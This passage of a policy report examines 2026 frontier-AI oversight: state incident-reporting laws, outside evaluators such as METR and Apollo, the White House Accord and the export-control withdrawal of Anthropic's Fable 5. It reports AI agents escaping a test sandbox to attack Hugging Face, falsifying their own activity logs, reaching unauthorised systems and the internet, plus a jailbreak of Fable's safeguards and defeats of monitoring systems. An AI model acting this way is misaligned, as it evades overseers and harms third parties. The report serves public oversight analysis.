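- someone steals or tampers with the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and a person dies or is injured as a result
- the developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, turns into actual harm
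- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

Only the last of these could apply here. A cautious lawyer would report the incident, because the model deceived its monitors during ordinary work and control of an electricity network could plausibly cause a billion dollars of damage. A less cautious lawyer could argue that a break-in that damaged nothing does not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

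If Larkfield decides to report, its deadlines are:

- Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m.: the New York office, the Illinois emergency management agency and the Illinois Attorney General
- Tuesday 16 March: California's Office of Emergency Services

If the model were still in control and people's lives were in imminent danger, Larkfield would have until 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

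The reporting periods may also start at different times. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days start from "discovering" the incident, a term the law does not define, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* notes. If Larkfield had strong evidence on 1 March but did not confirm the incident until 8 March, it might claim to have until 23 March to report it in California. That argument would not help it in New York or Illinois.

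European regulators may not hear about the incident. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and its preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. Larkfield's unreleased model is probably not covered, although the attack on another company makes this less certain. If the model were on sale in Europe and Larkfield had signed the Code, the company would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or two if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

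Had Larkfield found the problem on 7 December 2026, its only state deadline would have been California's, on 22 December.

The penalties are small for a company of this size. If Larkfield reported to none of the three states, and each counted the failure as one first violation, it could owe up to $3 million, or 0.33% of its revenue. The European maximum would be 3%, or $27 million. A company with a model this large but only $400 million in revenue would have the same duty to report to the states, though their penalty clauses for missed reports mention only large developers.

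None of the three state laws requires Larkfield to warn the electricity company or tell the public. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. California will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

In the first real case, a state official took a position much like the less cautious lawyer's. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The public learned of the hack because both companies chose to disclose it.

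KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's AI law covers incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The exclusion is less clear in the law's text, which exempts tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas ExploitGym measured hacking. Some of the agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, so one could argue that they deceived OpenAI outside the excluded kind of test. The state could still reasonably conclude that agents trying to cheat on a test had not shown a materially greater risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing a billion dollars of damage.

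A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible as a general rule, since minor reports could overwhelm a state office. But if the reporting system leaves out an attack on this scale, the state will mostly learn about disasters after they happen. Mission Local reports that the law also did not cover cases, disclosed later, in which models at Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems.

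State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, but on 22 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Alex Goryachev, who writes about AI governance. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development.

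### What companies have published, and enforcement so far

Most large developers already had a safety framework when SB 53 took effect, so the law mainly changed the legal status of those frameworks. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with the law. It covers weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI, loss of control and, unlike the Responsible Scaling Policy, cyberattacks. For individual models, a system card counts as the required report if it contains the information the law requires. The card for Mythos Preview goes far beyond the few facts and summaries required, so the legal minimum has probably made little difference to the most open companies, but it should matter more for those that published little before.

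The summaries of internal risks are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge their quality or tell whether every company has sent them. In February, California had not yet released its official reporting system and was directing companies to contact details on a website. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

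In an early complaint, a watchdog group alleged in February that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own safety commitments, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The accusation shows how the law can give force to a voluntary framework, because outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its commitments. But only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53, and no such case over the model has become public.

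Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he brought two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems. It says OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during tests, though these were not 80 confirmed attacks.

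Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and his office complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

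The suit seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would be trivial for OpenAI unless a court counted thousands of violations. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These remedies matter more than the penalties, so general consumer and nuisance law could do more to change how OpenAI tests its models than California's frontier AI statute. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

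The European Commission used its new powers within weeks of receiving them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Such requests come before any formal proceedings, and the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these rules.

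### Few powers to refuse a release

A company that satisfies SB 53 does not need anyone's permission to release a model. It must publish its report no later than the day of release, so officials may learn of the risks only when customers do. If the company assesses a model as dangerous but its framework allows the release, SB 53 gives the state no way to stop it. Attorney General Bonta could sue for a court order under other laws, as he has over OpenAI's testing.

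The New York and Illinois laws are closer to licensing in form. Both bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and need not show that a model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Besides ordering fixes or blocking a model, it can evaluate one before release, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But the Act does not make companies wait for approval. A company can keep selling until the Commission has noticed a problem, gathered evidence and decided to intervene. Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement, which run to early February 2027 at the latest,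 were "likely to set the tone for years".

### The case for starting with transparency

Amodei says Anthropic supported disclosure laws early on because nobody yet knew which safety measures to require, and this is the main argument for such laws. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that when Anthropic backed SB 53, it welcomed a principle of "trust but verify" in place of prescriptive technical rules, though it would have preferred a federal law.

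Disclosure also builds on what companies already do. A legal duty stops a company from quietly dropping its framework when competition gets harder, and gives its rivals less reason to fear that openness will put them at a disadvantage. It also gives employees and journalists a written standard for judging a company's conduct. A few months earlier, the February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex could have alleged only hypocrisy, not a breach of the law.

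There is also a political argument for passing a weak law, which can evidently be a foundation for a stronger one. SB 1047, which required outside audits and a shutdown switch, never became law, but SB 53 did after leaving out both requirements. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Within a year, New York had copied much of its wording and Illinois had added the audits back. Wiener told a conference in February that SB 53 would make a good national standard and predicted that California might also restore audits under its next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

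The critics' best point is that the company still writes the standard. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how a company sets its thresholds, but it does not limit how high they may be or specify which safeguards are good enough. Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones, because a company that promises to halt at a specific level of danger can break the law by continuing, while one that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" can continue and still comply. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a large company, but its lawyers may still prefer vaguer wording.

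Audits do not solve this problem. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, praises the Illinois law but notes that auditors under it will check whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance with a very poor framework. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would set minimum standards for frameworks but has not passed.

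Starting with transparency may also have slowed state AI policy. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped it up by "about two years". This is a rough guess, and some of the bill's requirements might have become outdated. But its audits would not have depended on knowing the right test in advance, so uncertainty about the technology was a weaker reason to drop them than to avoid detailed safety standards.

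The Hugging Face attack weakens the case for keeping only the present rules. Supporters expected disclosure to give governments the evidence for better laws, but the most useful evidence of the summer came from voluntary reports, and OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could examine. California could require companies to report serious near misses without first deciding how safe a model must be. That would keep the flexibility that made transparency attractive, and the state would not have to wait for somebody to be hurt.

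## Who checks what the companies say

Even when the law requires a company to report an incident, the report is the company's own account, so an outsider has to check it. That check can fail in several ways. The company may pick an assessor it expects to be lenient, or pay one that wants repeat business. It may show the assessor too little to support a firm conclusion, or bring the assessor in only after making the main decisions. It may control what the assessor publishes, and it may be free to carry on as before even after a damning report.

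Cars get a fuller check than frontier AI models. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a US government agency, crash-tests cars itself, publishes the results and sets national standards, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Assessors of frontier models mostly depend on the company for what they examine. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these assessors often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which makes their results less reliable.

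### The American testing centre

The US government's testing centre has had three names since the start of 2025. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. NIST (2025) described its job as being industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. Its scientists examine unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*

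The companies don't fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so it has no commercial reason to please them. But companies take part voluntarily, and neither they nor other federal agencies have to act on its findings. It is also very small, with $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total at about $15 million, counting half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years.

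The centre's leadership has changed repeatedly this year. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that this was partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Arvind Raman, who runs the parent institute, has been acting director since.

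The bigger loss for the public is that the centre no longer publishes its results. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House that month to let the centre resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It had still not done so by early November.

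By then, three of the centre's senior officials were moving to the White House, according to a report relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reports that some people think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Both could be right, because the move could help the centre advise the president privately but weaken its public reports on companies' models.

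### Britain and Europe

Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but Transformer reports that it has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts the British budget at about eight times the American one. The two ratios are roughly consistent, because only Transformer counts the loan, and they imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year.

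The British institute's results are easier to find than the American centre's. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre, though the Americans may have passed on findings that the companies did not publish. The British institute also has better connections within its government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

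The European Union's AI Office has the legal powers that both bodies lack, but its safety unit has only about 40 people. It gets some technical help from METR, the nonprofit evaluator that also works with the British institute. Europe's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models, but Charnock and colleagues note that it does not specify what that means in practice. One company could offer a few days with a finished model and another could offer months with its training data, and both could argue they had complied.

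### Evaluators inside the companies

METR has become the most important private evaluator. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. That is about seven times the American centre's annual funding from Congress.

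Reviewers therefore depend on companies more for access than for money. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR under the older kind of terms, relies solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers could not know what Anthropic would have done with a hostile review.

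On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a much better arrangement, in which six METR employees work as embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can publish their findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built.

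UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that METR may describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish freely. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them.

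Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI had let them in voluntarily, but judged that the terms did not meet Altman's promise.

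Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, six people will spend four months at the company investigating whether its models could secretly work against their developers. They will examine whether training encouraged such behaviour, whether hard testing brings it out, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask them to leave out confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

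| Arrangement | Access | What the company can keep out |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment report | The internal report only | Anything, including the whole review |
| METR's study of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, August to October | Internal data, results for unreleased models, staff interviews | Any non-public information, though METR can disclose that Anthropic removed it |
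| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October | About what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | Narrow categories such as customer data |
| Apollo's four months at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Confidential information, and staff remarks that nobody has confirmed |

In every case the company chose the assessor. The Associated Press reports that the companies can also limit outside evaluators' access or skip their evaluations altogether. METR works in both companies and also helps the British institute and the AI Office, so checks that look separate partly rely on the same small organisation.

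Embedding outside assessors in a company changes when they examine models as well as what they see. METR has often tested models shortly before release, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Testing at that stage is too late to catch a danger in a model that staff have been using for weeks, and METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not enough. OpenAI says its first embedded assessments will focus on models in training and internal use.

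### What the outsiders have found

The six researchers embedded at Anthropic do not appear to have published an assessment yet. METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's progress came from a separate study, as Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the study ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it began two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team.

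The study is still the best evidence of what deep access can achieve. METR compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reports. Nobody could have found that out from published material. But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers can't see why the company's account was too low. METR did at least publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

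The embedded team should have to withhold less, although an exception for model architecture could cover some of what makes a company's research fast. Companies have reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Smaller exercises have also found weaknesses. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR reported in October that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

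In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". These results partly rebut this, since one person can evidently find real faults in three weeks. But Krell's point is that nobody should assume the unexamined parts are sound, and he seems right, because a team that has to read employee-level volumes of documents while designing its own tests will miss things. He also seems right to want more embedded evaluators as models become more capable.

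Companies can also ignore what outside reviewers find. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run outside the company's control, but could not make them hard to shut down. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test and attacked Hugging Face. The report had not predicted that attack, and no rule required any of the four companies to act on its findings.

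An unfavourable review can lead to a correction. After criticising Anthropic's February risk report, METR published both its original review and an updated one because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the two had discussed.

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its automated-research threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thought METR's study left no room for confidence in that judgement. METR's estimate of the speed-up applied to a later internal model, which slightly weakens his argument, though he considers the two models reasonably close in ability. METR may have influenced Anthropic's later statement to financial regulators that the company as a whole had met the threshold, but Anthropic was free to disagree with METR and still decided for itself whether the threshold had been met.

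### The White House Accord

The broadest promise of outside checking came from a meeting at the White House on 29 September 2026. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It is two pages long, and one of those is signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

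1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. The company also has to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessor.

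The design is sensible because each layer can catch failures in the one before it. In September, for example, OpenAI's automatic shut-off failed when a model in training reached the internet. Under the accord, the internal team and then the outside assessor should test such a mechanism before anyone needs it.

But the accord sets no deadline for putting the layers in place. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The published wording does not require them to release an assessor's report, and a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether they were doing so.

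Supporters can reply that six competitors signed the same commitments, which makes it harder for any one of them to treat outside assessment as a competitive disadvantage. The text also leaves open the possibility that the measures will later become law. Companies such as xAI, which got an F in the summer's AI Safety Index, probably have the most to do under the accord, and Anthropic the least.

The accord could also give a company an excuse to do less than it had promised. OpenAI presented its November agreements with evaluators as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's more demanding promise of employee-level access, made 17 days before the accord, and feared that the company was backing away from that promise. He also allowed that the pilot might lead to something better.

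### The precedent in banking

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. In the United States, these examiners work for the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. They read internal documents, question staff and send the bank mostly confidential findings that it must address. If it does not, the regulator can fine it or restrict its business. The Comptroller's office gets most of its money from fees on the banks it supervises, but a bank cannot choose its examiners, dismiss them or refuse to pay.

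METR has none of these powers and works at Anthropic by invitation. It does have the advantage of being able to say publicly what bank examiners usually have to keep private. New York's planned AI office is closer to the banking model in one respect, because developers will have to fund it whether or not they like its conclusions.

Bank examiners have a long record of growing too close to the banks they supervise, a problem known as regulatory capture. Examiners may spend years among the same people, depend on them for explanations and hope to work for them one day. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what had gone wrong with its supervision. He reported in 2009 that its examiners had deferred too much to the banks and that staff were afraid to speak up.

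When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. They had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them in time. Better access alone may not solve the problem at AI companies either, since METR lacks even the legal powers these supervisors had.

The conditions for capture exist at Anthropic, which encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with alignment colleagues. This should help METR learn more, but it will also make harsh conclusions more awkward to write. METR's blunt verdict on the August risk report suggests that it has kept its independence so far, but it reached that verdict in a study with a fixed end date.

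Bank regulators rotate examiners between banks to reduce the risk that they become too lenient with a bank they know well. AI evaluators could rotate between companies too, but few people have the skills, and companies may hesitate to admit someone who has just spent six months with a rival. Publishing the evidence behind each evaluation would be a better safeguard, because outsiders could then see whether its conclusion was too favorable to the company.

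### What public expertise would cost

A government with its own experts would not have to rely entirely on what invited evaluators report. IFP recommends that Congress give the American centre at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials and frontier companies directly. That sum is more than eight times the centre's present appropriation, but it would only bring American funding roughly level with Britain's.

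A draft of the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for the centre, but most Democrats objected to its provision overriding state laws. Transformer reported in July that their opposition had all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. A House spending limit keeps the AI Security and Innovation Act to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said that with that sum the centre could do much the same work as it does now, but "maybe a little bit better".

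That bill would also write the centre's duties into law, making the centre harder for a hostile administration to dismantle. The House Science Committee's text (2026) gives the Commerce Department 60 days to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", which would be a fourth name for the centre.

Some of the money would have to go toward working out how to test. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even for tasks as simple as booking a flight. An assessor who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

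Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what government testing is for if the largest companies are also supposed to set up their own evaluations or hire outsiders to do them. One answer is that a public body can check the private evaluators' work and continue evaluating a company after it stops inviting them. The American centre probably has enough expertise to start, since Transformer describes its technical staff as among the best in Washington. In July, the staff included Paul Christiano as head of AI safety.

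The centre would also need officials to listen. It seems to have tested Anthropic's models in June, days before the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw them, but Transformer found that the test results had little influence on the decision.

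## Whether governments could stop a model or handle an emergency

The clearest test so far of whether a government could stop a frontier model came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models off the market within hours. The department used export controls because it had no law designed for the purpose, and its evidence that the models were dangerous has since come to look weak.

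### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

Ten days earlier, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump had told officials to design a "voluntary framework" for powerful models. A company that joined could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of the models' hacking ability. Trump had refused to sign an earlier draft because he thought it too regulatory. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* notes that the final text was almost the same except for the review period, which fell from 90 days to 30.

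On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to let any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees, use either model. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

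Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government. What happened next is disputed. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness".

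Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic had also let American and British officials test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

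The technical evidence published since then favours Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. These were Anthropic's own tests, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, and the government has not publicly identified a specific threat. Officials had some reason to worry. If outsiders could get past the safeguards in three days, somebody might soon find a broader jailbreak, and Anthropic itself considered the model better at hacking than all but the most skilled people.

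The Commerce Department let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. It had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future models and report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), he kept the right to reimpose the controls.

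### What export controls could not reach

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to restrict access to an AI model.

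Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written afterwards, expresses more doubt. One regulation the department cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered nearly every foreigner in the world. The department also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

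The main legal difficulty is that using Fable may not count as receiving an export. American law treats the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a user in Berlin or Boston receives only Fable's answers, not its weights or code, and the Commerce Department has traditionally regarded cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members did not think existing law already covered it.

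The government could reply that access to a model amounts to release, because a rival can ask it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of this practice, called distillation. The Harvard Law Review counters that the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release of its source code, even though a determined engineer can sometimes work the code out. The government could also treat each dangerous answer as an export, because it might contain information needed to build a controlled hacking tool. This argument is better, but the letter restricted the models themselves and named no such tools. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but now that the controls are gone, a judge may never settle the question.

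A narrower order would have been legally safer but less useful. The weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, but they never leave Anthropic's computers, so an order limited to them would not have affected customers. It would also have locked out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

Even if the letter was lawful, it did not address some of the dangers that worry people most. Anthropic's American staff could legally go on using both models and training better ones. If the company had been able to check its customers' nationality, it could have kept selling to Americans too. Export controls would also have been little help in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test, because the escape required no export.

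The Commerce Department could not withdraw Kimi K2.7 by writing to Anthropic, because Moonshot AI makes that model. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction on Anthropic's models was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, emphasised that the people who lost access included security teams that used the models to find and repair flaws.

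### Licensing in practice

Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. No law required OpenAI to wait, and Sam Altman said publicly that he did not think the process was ideal, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

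Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events amount to a licensing system. He made the case in August in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and again in October in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. The framework is formally voluntary, but a company that refuses a request risks an export-control letter. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion by 26 June.

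Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and says the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate. He objects to doing it secretly and without limits. An administration could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or give its own party early access before an election. Anthropic had particular reason to fear unequal treatment. It was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" in March, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking ability.

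Conner seems right about the power that officials now have. Trump's order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and a company can still refuse to take part without breaking any law, but this gives little protection to a company that can lose its main product in an evening. However, "licensing" is too generous a word for the procedure, since an applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, get reasons for a refusal and appeal.

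The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and has not published it. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore do not know which models the framework covers or whether a company that joins may still share an unreleased model with a foreign government. Such sharing matters a good deal to Britain, whose testing institute depends on companies' cooperation.

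Some secrecy makes sense because companies could train their models for a published hacking test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a rough cutoff, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the classified test gives the government a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, which any workable licensing system would need.

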